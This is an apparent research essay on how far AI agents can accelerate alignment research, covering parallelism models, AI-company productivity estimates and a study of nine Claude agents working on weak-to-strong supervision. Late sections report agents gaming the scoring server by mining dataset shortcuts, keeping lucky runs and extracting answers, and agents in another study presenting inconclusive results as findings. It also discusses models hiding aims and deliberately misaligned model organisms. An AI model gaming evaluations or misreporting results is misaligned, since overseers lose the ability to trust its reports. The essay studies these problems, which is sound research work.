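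In what Soares calls a "crappy toy model", every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years, so a hundred leaders take as long as one. Several readers objected that approaches are unlikely to all take the same time. Suppose instead that each approach takes 30 years on average, and that an unfinished approach has the same chance of succeeding in any year, however long its leader has worked on it. With n independent approaches, the average wait for the first success is then 30/n years. Ten leaders working separately would need three years on average, as fast as if they had shared the work perfectly.

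Another reader pointed out that each approach may need a minimum time before it can pay off. If the minimum is ten years and the random wait adds an average of twenty, one leader still needs 30 years on average. Ten leaders need 10 + 20/10, or 12 years, and a thousand need just over ten. In this version, the minimum time acts as the serial share. Because people can explore different directions at once, we can infer little about the length of that minimum from the fact that researchers don't stack.

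The calculation also assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. If they all rest on the same mistaken premise, trying a hundred of them is hardly better than trying one. This may be a bigger problem for agents built on the same model than for human researchers who disagree with each other.

Other readers questioned whether researchers really fail to stack. One argued that early researchers map the problem, so newcomers waste less time even if they reject everyone else's approach. Another partly blamed the alignment community's habits. Academic researchers usually have to build on earlier work to get published, but the community's online forums reward people for inventing their own frameworks. If that's right, managers could get more stacking by changing what they reward.

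Christiano has doubted that safety research is harder to do in parallel than other AI research. In an interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he wanted people to pursue conceptual questions about which approaches would scale to very powerful systems, run experiments on human reasoning, and do the engineering that turns both into training methods. He thought each kind of work would suit different people, and that all of it except the conceptual questions was very open to experiment.

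He also said that some people at OpenAI had started from the idea of debate between AIs and others from amplification, which breaks a hard question into easier ones, and that by 2019 their experiments were becoming more alike. This counts against Soares's view, but the evidence is weak because the two ideas were already similar in theory. Christiano also found it harder to see how to spend money on conceptual work than on the rest. That supports the view that conceptual work is hard to scale up, but the obstacle may be a shortage of suitable people rather than a long chain of dependent steps.

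### The novelty bottleneck

Liang tries to say how much human work remains when agents do the rest. In this model, a task consists of E small decisions, and a share ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. People must specify the novel decisions. They also check the output, correct errors and break the task into pieces, and the model assumes that each of these costs grows in proportion to E:

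human effort = (ν + cost of checking + cost of correcting + cost of splitting) × E

Each of the four terms in the bracket is an average amount of human effort per decision, so a task twice as large takes twice the effort. Better agents make the bracket smaller, but effort still grows with the task unless all four terms reach zero.

Liang's simulations assume that splitting the work takes no effort. One unit is the effort a person puts into specifying one novel decision. When 30 percent of decisions are novel, people spend an average of 0.84 units per decision. More than half of this, about 0.49, goes on correcting errors, because the simulated agent gets 70 percent of the novel decisions wrong. With a much more capable agent that also catches most of its own errors, the total falls to 0.36, of which people spend 0.30 specifying what they want.

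For alignment research, the crucial assumption is that ν stays the same as the job grows. Suppose a team makes 20 judgements while designing an honesty test, and agents then run 1,000 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one decision, people made about 2 percent of the decisions. If the agents run 100,000 scenarios of the same kind, the same 20 judgements are enough, and the share falls to 0.02 percent. This is the situation Gustafson described. But if the team uses its agents to study a hundred new kinds of dishonesty, each kind may need 20 judgements of its own, in which case the human work grows a hundredfold, much as Liang predicts.

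Liang accepts that one high-level choice can settle many smaller ones, but still expects human effort to grow almost in proportion to the size of the task. The honesty example suggests that this holds only when the task raises new questions rather than repeating old ones.

Novelty would also fall if agents learned from people's answers as they worked. If ν were inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, the effort of specifying would grow only with the logarithm of E, so a million decisions would take about twice as much specifying as a thousand. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system showed this pattern within a single task.

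The amount of checking doesn't have to grow with the task. To estimate the agents' error rate to within two percentage points, a person needs to check about 2,400 randomly chosen decisions, whether the agents made a hundred thousand or ten million. But a sample of that size will almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in a million decisions, and a single error may matter in safety work.

The equation doesn't show that the novel part of a task is "serial", as Liang calls it. The model treats decisions as roughly independent, and the paper later divides the human effort among a team. With very capable agents, a task of 5,000 decisions would take one person about 500 units of time and a team of 18 about 55. Beyond that size, adding another person would take more time in coordination than it saved. Liang argues separately that insight is serial because each breakthrough depends on understanding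 the previous one. That may well be true of some research, but it is an extra claim about how discoveries depend on each other, which ν doesn't measure.

### How hard alignment turns out to be

How much of the work experiments can settle also depends on how hard alignment is. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of possible difficulty from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP as the steps in between. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

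The scale can be read as a measure of total effort. *How hard a problem is alignment* argues that placing alignment on the scale requires first working out how hard each label is. Suppose, for illustration, that making steam engines safe took 20,000 person-years over 200 years, or an average of 100 people at a time. Two thousand people could put in as many person-years within a decade, but they might still have to wait for engines to go into service and fail. Even a good estimate of total effort would therefore leave open how many years the work would take.

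Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, describes the trivial and steam-engine worlds in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) as those in which developers only have to train away behavioural faults that are easy to detect. Experiments can settle most questions in these worlds. Researchers change the training and rerun the test to see whether the fault has gone, and agents can do much of this for them. Hubinger doesn't expect developers to fail in such a world. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagrees, arguing that governments and developers don't yet take the risk of extinction seriously enough.

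Hubinger thinks alignment could easily be as hard as the Apollo program. People can currently read what a model did and judge whether it was wrong, which gives researchers a ground truth for testing their methods. They will lose it once models do things too complex for people to understand. The misaligned models found so far were also easy to catch because they tended to state their bad intentions in their written reasoning. His biggest worry is heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which could reward a model for seeking power and hiding its aims. In early 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from such training at 20 to 25 percent. By November 2025, he thought developers had not done enough of it to test the prediction.

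Experiments would still be useful in an Apollo world, but they would settle fewer questions. Hubinger recommends studying "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately misaligned in a known way so that they can measure whether a method detects or fixes the fault. They then have to judge whether the method would also work on a fault that nobody planted, in a stronger model that may be hiding it. Hubinger also wants a science of generalisation for predicting the results of different kinds of training, because developers may eventually have to align a model in one attempt without being able to tell whether they succeeded.

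For problems near the P-versus-NP end of the scale, experiments might settle very little. Mathematicians have the advantage that a computer can check a proof, however hard it was to find. Alignment researchers would have the same advantage only if they could state what they want precisely enough to prove it.

Success with current models is weak evidence about where alignment falls on this scale. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode", and reports that Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. A team that plans for alignment to be like the steam engine will fill its list with known failures, which its agents may get through quickly. If alignment is closer to Apollo, the team could finish the list and still not know whether the next model is safe.

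## Estimating what extra experiments are worth

Once a planner knows which tasks agents will speed up, the next step is to estimate how much it helps to run experiments faster if the conceptual work doesn't speed up. In the half-and-half example, Amdahl's law gave a speedup of 1.98 and Gustafson's law gave 50.5. Much of that gap comes from an assumption about whether extra experiments can make up for missing conceptual work. Economists express this assumption as a number, which a team can try to estimate.

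### How readily experiments replace conceptual work

Extra left shoes are useless without right ones, while margarine will do most of what butter does. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs falls between these cases. It appears in the constant-elasticity production function, a formula that turns quantities of two inputs into a quantity of output. Let X be the amount of experimental work and C the amount of conceptual work, both relative to their levels before agents arrived, and let w be the weight on experiments:

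progress = (w·X^ρ + (1 − w)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 0, progress equals the smaller of X and C. At σ = 1, the formula becomes X^w × C^(1−w), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. When X and C are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and progress is their weighted average.

In this example, the two kinds of work have equal weight, conceptual work stays at 1 and experiments rise to 100. When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and progress is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98. When σ = 1, progress is the square root of 100, or 10. The table shows some other cases.

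| σ | Experiments × 10 | Experiments × 100 | Experiments × 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | None |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 | None |

Whenever σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much benefit extra experiments can add, however many a team runs. At σ = 0.5, the team gets most of that benefit from its first tenfold increase, and the next hundredfold increase adds less than a fifth of a unit. At σ = 0.8, the limit is so high that the team might not notice it for years.

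Gustafson's 50.5 is in the bottom row because his formula adds up all the work as if every unit were interchangeable. Amdahl's 1.98 appears at σ = 0.5, but this is a coincidence. His law describes a job that needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, so σ is 0, where the table gives 1. The rest of his speedup comes from moving people between the two kinds of work.

### Where the freed time goes

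The table assumes that nobody does more conceptual work than before. But in the half-and-half example, people moved from experiments to conceptual work, and this alone raised the team's progress from 1 to 1.98.

The same effect applies to the other rows. Suppose an hour of experimental work yields 100 times as much as before and people divide their time to maximize progress. At σ = 0.5, they spend only 9 percent of their time on experiments, and progress is 3.3 instead of 1.98. At σ = 1, the best division is still half and half, so progress stays at 10. With perfect substitutes, everyone drops conceptual work to run experiments, and progress is 100.

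Amdahl's figure for a fixed job therefore holds only if the people released from experiments can do the slow part. If that part needs rare skills, some of them can't. If the released people are half as productive at conceptual work as those already doing it, the speedup is about 1.5. If they can't do it at all, or if the slow part is a year of watching a deployed model, the speedup is 1, however fast the experiments become. A manager who expects to double a team's progress by automating its experiments should first find out how many of the people now running experiments could design an honesty metric.

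### Fourfold output, less than twofold progress

The best public evidence on how faster tasks affect overall progress comes from AI companies, and it concerns AI research in general.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes a survey asking technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes what appears to be the same survey, which covered 130 people from research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported about four times as much output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases in such estimates.

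The system card put the effect on overall progress at less than a doubling. Promising ideas still need testing at scale, which takes computing power as well as people. Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress this way would require a productivity gain of about 40×, roughly ten times the gain it observed. If progress grows as a fixed power of staff output, that power is about 0.19, and fourfold output makes progress only about 30 percent faster.

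Anthropic also investigated early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but were smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. For some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Later statements are similar. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 again found no sustained doubling due to AI. It also quotes METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which suspected that the original 4× figure was too high.

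METR had several reasons to distrust such surveys. In its May review of an earlier one at Anthropic, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions. People also choose different tasks when the work takes less time. In a study of transcripts from coding agents, METR (2026) warned that people who finish AI-assisted tasks ten times faster probably don't create ten times as much value, because they would never have done some of those tasks by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they didn't save the company four years of work.

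METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and value in its own survey, defining value as what a person's team or managers would find valuable. Respondents estimated the gain in value at about 2× in March 2026. This is still a self-report, but it is closer to what a planner needs to know.

### Greenblatt's critique

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), complained that nobody outside the company could tell what "4×" meant. An employee might mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. They might instead mean that AI is worth as much as quadrupling the staff. Or they might mean it is worth as much as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt calls this last meaning serial labour acceleration, and it is worth much more than the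 same multiple in headcount because extra people can't work in parallel on steps that each depend on the one before.

His own low-confidence guess for serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone. To convert labour speedups into progress, he uses a Cobb–Douglas formula in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power for experiments has an exponent of 0.45. If labour becomes four times faster and computing power stays fixed, research on better algorithms speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times faster. With his guess of 1.55×, overall progress speeds up by only about 18 percent.

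By this formula, progress doubles when labour is 5.3 times faster. If the survey was measuring serial labour acceleration, Greenblatt therefore doubts Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take something like 40×. But the formula is also rough. He considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold acceleration would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times faster. He wants companies to publish the exact survey questions and to survey people who have thought hard about the different meanings of acceleration.

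### From eight times the code to research output

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by asking how much more research is implied by the increase in code merged at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic contributors merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. (Anthropic's article describes the baseline inconsistently, but it also says that output per engineer was flat over those four years.) Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

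He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that agents speed up only coding, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. At σ = 1, what Kwa calls the researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. AI is then as useful as having every researcher work 2.83 times faster at everything, so the uplift is the same quantity as Greenblatt's serial labour acceleration.

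For other values of σ, he has to separate two explanations for the extra code. Researchers may produce more code per hour, or they may spend more hours coding. If g is the gain in code per hour, β the original share of time spent coding, U the uplift and M the observed increase in code, and if researchers divide their time in the best way, then

U = (β·g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

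Kwa sets M to 8 and β to 0.5, and works out g and U for each σ.

| σ | Gain in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The top row is impossible because researchers can free up only so much time. Even if they gave all their time to their other work, they could at most double it. If code is useful only in fixed proportion to that work, they would then have a use for only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

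In the other rows, σ hardly affects the uplift. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend fewer hours coding, so producing eight times the code requires an enormous productivity gain per hour, but the extra code adds less value. If code is a good substitute, part of the increase comes from spending more hours coding, so the gain per hour is smaller but adds more value.

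The cancellation depends on the observed increase being about eightfold. It is almost exact when M is e², about 7.4, and fails when M is much larger. If the observed increase were a hundredfold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.8 at σ = 0.5, 10 at σ = 1 and 26 at σ = 2. An alignment team whose agents produce a hundred times as many experiments can't use Kwa's result to avoid estimating σ.

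Kwa also uses the table to narrow down σ. He finds it reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times faster per hour and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17 percent of their time on it. If so, σ is at least 0.5. The estimate relies heavily on people dividing their time well. One reader pointed out that someone who already believes σ is low should instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing too much code. People can misjudge where their time is best spent, since METR found in 2025 that experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent.

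Kwa then considers two assumptions that lower the estimate. If agents speed up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Agents may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 2.

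Some of the code may also be barely worth having. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He gives a lower bound on the value of such work. If people choose to do it and are less than 25 times faster at it, work that would once have taken an hour must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of the core work they would otherwise do by hand.

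His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5× from coding agents alone. It would be higher if AI also helped with the rest of the work; a 1.3-fold gain there, for example, would raise an uplift of 2.83× to 3.22×. Anthropic has found some evidence of such help. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. A Claude model judging the results preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

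Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2× is plausible but thinks the note puts too much weight on a single metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5×. For that increase, Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. So the dispute is mostly about how much the extra code is worth, not about σ.

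Even Kwa's higher figure is consistent with Anthropic's claim that progress has not doubled. He applies Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and finds that an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster. Doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt's threshold of 5.3 is higher because he also counts progress from larger training runs. METR (2026) refers readers to METR's later, fuller assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, dated 5 November 2026, which is based on much more internal information.

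### Can plentiful work replace scarce work?

Readers of Greenblatt's essay disagreed about whether speedups like these must soon run into a bottleneck. One reader, reasoning as Amdahl did, argued that if a company makes its slowest step four times faster, it can go only as fast as its next slowest step allows. Most employees could then feel four times as productive while the company barely sped up.

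Another reader replied that the old mixture of work may never have been necessary. A company that splits its effort evenly between two kinds of work does so because of what each costs. If one becomes a thousand times cheaper, the company can do far more of it and find ways around the other. Algorithmic research and buying more computers may have contributed about equally to past AI progress, but if algorithmic research became a thousand times faster while computer purchases continued at their old pace, progress could still be faster for some time. He accepted that Amdahl's reasoning applies to a true bottleneck, a step that takes the same amount of the same work for every unit of progress, but he doubted that most of the things people call bottlenecks are like that.

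*When AI builds itself* contains evidence for both sides. As Anthropic's staff merged more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and the article cites Amdahl's law. But Anthropic now also has Claude review every change. In a test on past incidents on the company's website, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Plentiful machine review can evidently replace some human review, though it would have missed most of those bugs.

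Alignment research has examples of both kinds too. A team that can't predict which of fifty monitoring methods will catch a deceptive model could spend months reasoning about it, or its agents could build all fifty and test them on models with known faults. Running more experiments replaces much of the thinking here, so σ is high. But suppose the team must decide whether catching planted faults is good evidence about faults that nobody planted. This looks like a true bottleneck, because testing another five hundred methods on the same models doesn't settle the question, and the team has to ask it again whenever a new model behaves differently. Experiments on other kinds of models might still ease the bottleneck, but only if someone works out which comparison would be informative.

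Using a single σ for all alignment research is therefore a simplification. σ may also fall as the number of experiments grows, because a team will probably start with the most informative experiments that can substitute for thinking.

### Using the estimates for alignment

The company figures make it hard to believe that non-coding work is a strict bottleneck in AI research, unless most of the additional code is useless. They also show that progress can grow much less than output. Eight times the code became perhaps 2.5 times the research labour, and less than twice the progress. An alignment team that reports a hundredfold increase in experiments should also expect a much smaller increase in progress, and it will probably need computing power for those experiments as well.

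They can't supply σ for alignment. An AI company can partly check its estimates of progress in training methods by seeing whether its next model scores better. Alignment researchers have no comparable score for whether they are closer to a trustworthy model. Kwa's method avoids measuring progress directly by assuming that people spend their time where it is most valuable. An alignment team could do the same by recording how it divides its time as experiments get faster. If experiments became 20 times faster and the team cut the share of its time spent on them from half to about 18 percent, it would be acting as if σ were 0.5. But this only shows what the researchers believe experiments are worth, and they could be wrong.

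Alignment may also gain less than AI research in general. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 did particularly well at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear and continuous score. It performed below expert level at writing up open-ended research and at conceptual argument. To the extent that alignment depends more on those two skills, people will have to do more of the work.

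A planner can often decide without knowing σ exactly. Suppose agents have already made experiments ten times as plentiful, and the team can fund either another tenfold increase or enough good researchers to double its conceptual work. With equal weights, the researchers are the better choice at σ = 0.5, raising progress to 3.3 compared with 1.98 for the experiments. At σ = 1, the experiments are better, raising progress to 10 compared with 4.5 for the researchers. The two options are equally good at a σ a little above 0.7, so the team only has to judge whether σ for its own problem is above or below that value. Varying the number of agents and measuring the results would give better evidence of that than any survey.

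## Running many automated researchers on one measurable problem

Wen and colleagues provide some of these measurements in their April 2026 study. They kept the number of agents at nine, varied how the agents started and worked, and used a problem where software could score every attempt.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers align models largely by having people rate the models' answers, which stops working once the answers are too complex for people to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed a version of this problem that researchers can study today, in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor.

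The researchers first train the small model, the teacher, on correct answers. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model, the student, on those labels. The student may simply learn the teacher's mistakes. But it may also outperform its teacher, because it already knows a lot about the task and the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. To find out how well the student could have done, the researchers train another copy of it on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling. The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is

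PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chat replies, the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that is right 64.6 percent of the time has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4 percent of the time has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. Because PGR is a ratio, the same gain in accuracy raises it more when the gap is smaller. One percentage point adds 0.05 here, but would add 0.25 if the teacher and the ceiling were only four points apart.

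When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is close to the task that Anthropic's agents later worked on.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

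Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The gap between them was large, but the teacher still did better than guessing, and a training run took less than two hours. They prepared three datasets, one for choosing the better of two chat replies, one for judging whether a maths solution was correct, and one for judging whether code was correct. Each had one test set that resembled the training examples and another that differed from them.

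The nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with code for training models and for several earlier methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. To test an idea, an agent sent its student's predictions to a remote server, which held the correct answers and returned only the PGR.

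Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat dataset, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 for computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. A single agent would have needed 33 days to work that many hours, but nobody knows what PGR it would have reached.

Most of the winning ideas are easy to understand. One, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher's labels as unreliable. It has the untrained student choose between the replies, using several wordings and both orders, and estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. It then combines the student's choices with the teacher's labels to produce corrected labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the process with the trained student's choices. Another idea, which the researchers described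 as alien, has a PGR of 0.75. It discards the half of the examples whose labels fit worst with which examples the student treats as similar.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from code for the old ones. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, and it is a good reason not to conclude that the agents had better ideas. But it isn't an argument against using agents, because people can't run that many experiments for $22 an hour.

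A bigger problem is that the agents could submit as often as they liked, and 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test data. Some of those will have scored well by luck, so the true figure is probably lower.

### Different starting points

Before the agents began, a person gave each of them a different research direction. The researchers described these directions as "very ambiguous and short" (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 454*). One was to combine weak supervision with methods that draw out a model's knowledge without labels. Another, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), was to consider weighting some training examples more than others.

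The researchers also ran a team of nine without assigned directions. It improved more slowly and finished at almost three times the human score, which means a little under 0.7. With only one team of each kind, some of the difference could be luck, but the researchers also recorded what the agents were working on. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers then measured how widely the team was spread with Shannon entropy:

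H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If six work on self-training and three on filtering, H is about 0.9 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the effective number of families, which is 9 in the first case and about 1.9 in the second. The team without directions soon crowded into a few families, especially self-training, while the team with directions stayed spread out.

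More detailed guidance made things worse in smaller trials during development, when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, again including self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents committed to these ideas wasted computing power they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

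A fixed workflow also hurt performance. The researchers told agents to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a small test, train in full and analyse the results. Agents following these steps would rush into full training even when the idea depended on an untested hypothesis. Without the steps, agents first ran a quick experiment that used little compute, and trained in full only if the result supported the hypothesis.

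Agents did best when the researchers copied all the agents' findings into each sandbox for them to browse. When agents had to query a remote database instead, they mostly searched by keyword, so they missed findings they didn't know to look for.

### What the collapse means for adding agents

Suppose each research direction has a 10 percent chance of leading to a good method, independently of the others. If nine agents each explore a different direction, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one direction works. If all nine explore the same two directions, the chance is 19 percent. Adding ninety more agents to those two directions would explore them faster but would not raise the chance. The amount of work grows with the number of agents, as in Gustafson's law, but the number of directions limits the chance of success.

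Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found something similar when they had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal. They repeated this 50 times per topic and estimated the effective number of distinct ideas among the proposals. Divided by group size, this number fell from 1.03 for groups of three to 0.47 for groups of seven. That works out to about 3.1 distinct ideas for the small groups and 3.3 for the large ones, so more than doubling the group size added almost no distinct ideas. Groups with denser communication also converged sooner. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the study doesn't show whether the ideas work.

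The obvious remedy is to start the agents in different places. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes parallel search agents that began with nearly identical queries, found overlapping evidence and failed in similar ways. Generating many possible first queries and choosing the most varied ones improved results on multi-step questions by five to seven points with the same amount of computing.

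Giving agents different starting points doesn't always help, however. In the later study of known alignment failures, Chen and colleagues gave teams of five agents either five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks, one shared idea, or none, and ran each kind of team seven times. The five ideas made the search broader at first (1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, although the differences were within the margin of error.

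The results may differ for several reasons. The later study used a newer model and gave its agents detailed proposals, which had also worked badly in the April trials. Jailbreaks are also a well-studied problem, so agents may have converged on a method because it was known to work. Convergence does more harm when nobody knows which method is best. A team can check whether it has converged too early by forcing a few agents to work outside the popular families of methods. If those agents do as well as the rest, it probably has, and it needs to explore more directions before adding agents.

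Cutting off communication would keep agents apart, but they would lose the benefit of each other's results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a team working on sycophancy, the team closed 17 percent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23 percent. But each version had only one run, and repeated runs of a single version differed by more than these 6 percentage points.

Even with plenty of directions to explore, thousands of agents probably couldn't compress months of this work into hours, although Wen and colleagues suggest they could in principle. Agents design each experiment after seeing the results of the last one. If developing a good method takes 20 rounds of training at two hours each, it takes 40 hours no matter how many agents are working. Starting many variants at once could save some rounds, but only when agents can guess which variants they will need.

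### Where the gains stopped

The researchers took two of the best methods from the chat dataset and tried them on maths and code. They adjusted settings such as the learning rate but didn't change the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

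They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people found helpful. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical post as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method depends on the student having clear preferences of its own, and the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked for these preferences badly, since they only had the model choose between A and B in a single word. Because this method failed under only one set-up, the trial is little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

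The agents also gamed the score. Some found patterns in the datasets that revealed the answers without help from the teacher. Others kept whichever training runs came out well by chance, or used the scoring server to work out some of the correct answers. The researchers hadn't predicted any of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

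Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a way to make a scoring server harder to exploit. Their server told an agent only whether its latest model had beaten its best so far, not the score. Across eight datasets, agents did as well with this single bit as with full scores, or better. The restriction also limits how far measured accuracy can differ from accuracy on new examples of the same kind. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of replies, few enough that 5,000 test examples ensure, with 95 percent confidence, a gap of at most 4.7 percentage points.

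This would limit how much agents gain from lucky runs, but they could still use patterns that hold throughout a dataset, because those patterns also work on new examples from it. Some of the shortcuts in the April study even worked on test sets meant to be different. To catch such shortcuts, someone has to read the methods or try them on an unrelated problem.

### Does this free people for vaguer problems?

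Wen and colleagues argue that when people work on well-specified problems, they have less time for vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can move to that work.

The study gives some support for this. The researchers say they can understand and check the agents' solutions in far less time than it takes to come up with their own. But they also put substantial effort into building the datasets, removing exploitable patterns, and later patching the loopholes that agents found. As with the judgements behind an honesty test, this effort is worthwhile if agents keep using the same environment. If every new problem needs its own environment, people may end up maintaining tests instead of running experiments.

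There is better evidence that the vaguer work still needs people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results like conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested ideas on small, hand-made datasets and presented inconclusive results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of these problems, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

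Both runs also ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, even though the agents could see how much was left and had instructions to use it. Without a score to improve, they didn't find a use for the extra capacity. This evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Newer models may do better. For now, the proposed division of labour seems sensible, provided that the people it frees can do the open-ended work.

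### Is evaluation the new bottleneck?

The researchers' other claim, that the bottleneck is moving from generating ideas to designing evaluations, fits their own experience. Of the three datasets they prepared, they could use only the chat dataset for the agents' main search, because agents had found ways to solve the other two without using the teacher or the student's knowledge. More agents would have found those shortcuts sooner. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when a score reliably separates good ideas from bad ones, but if the score is faulty, more experiments give agents more chances to find the fault.

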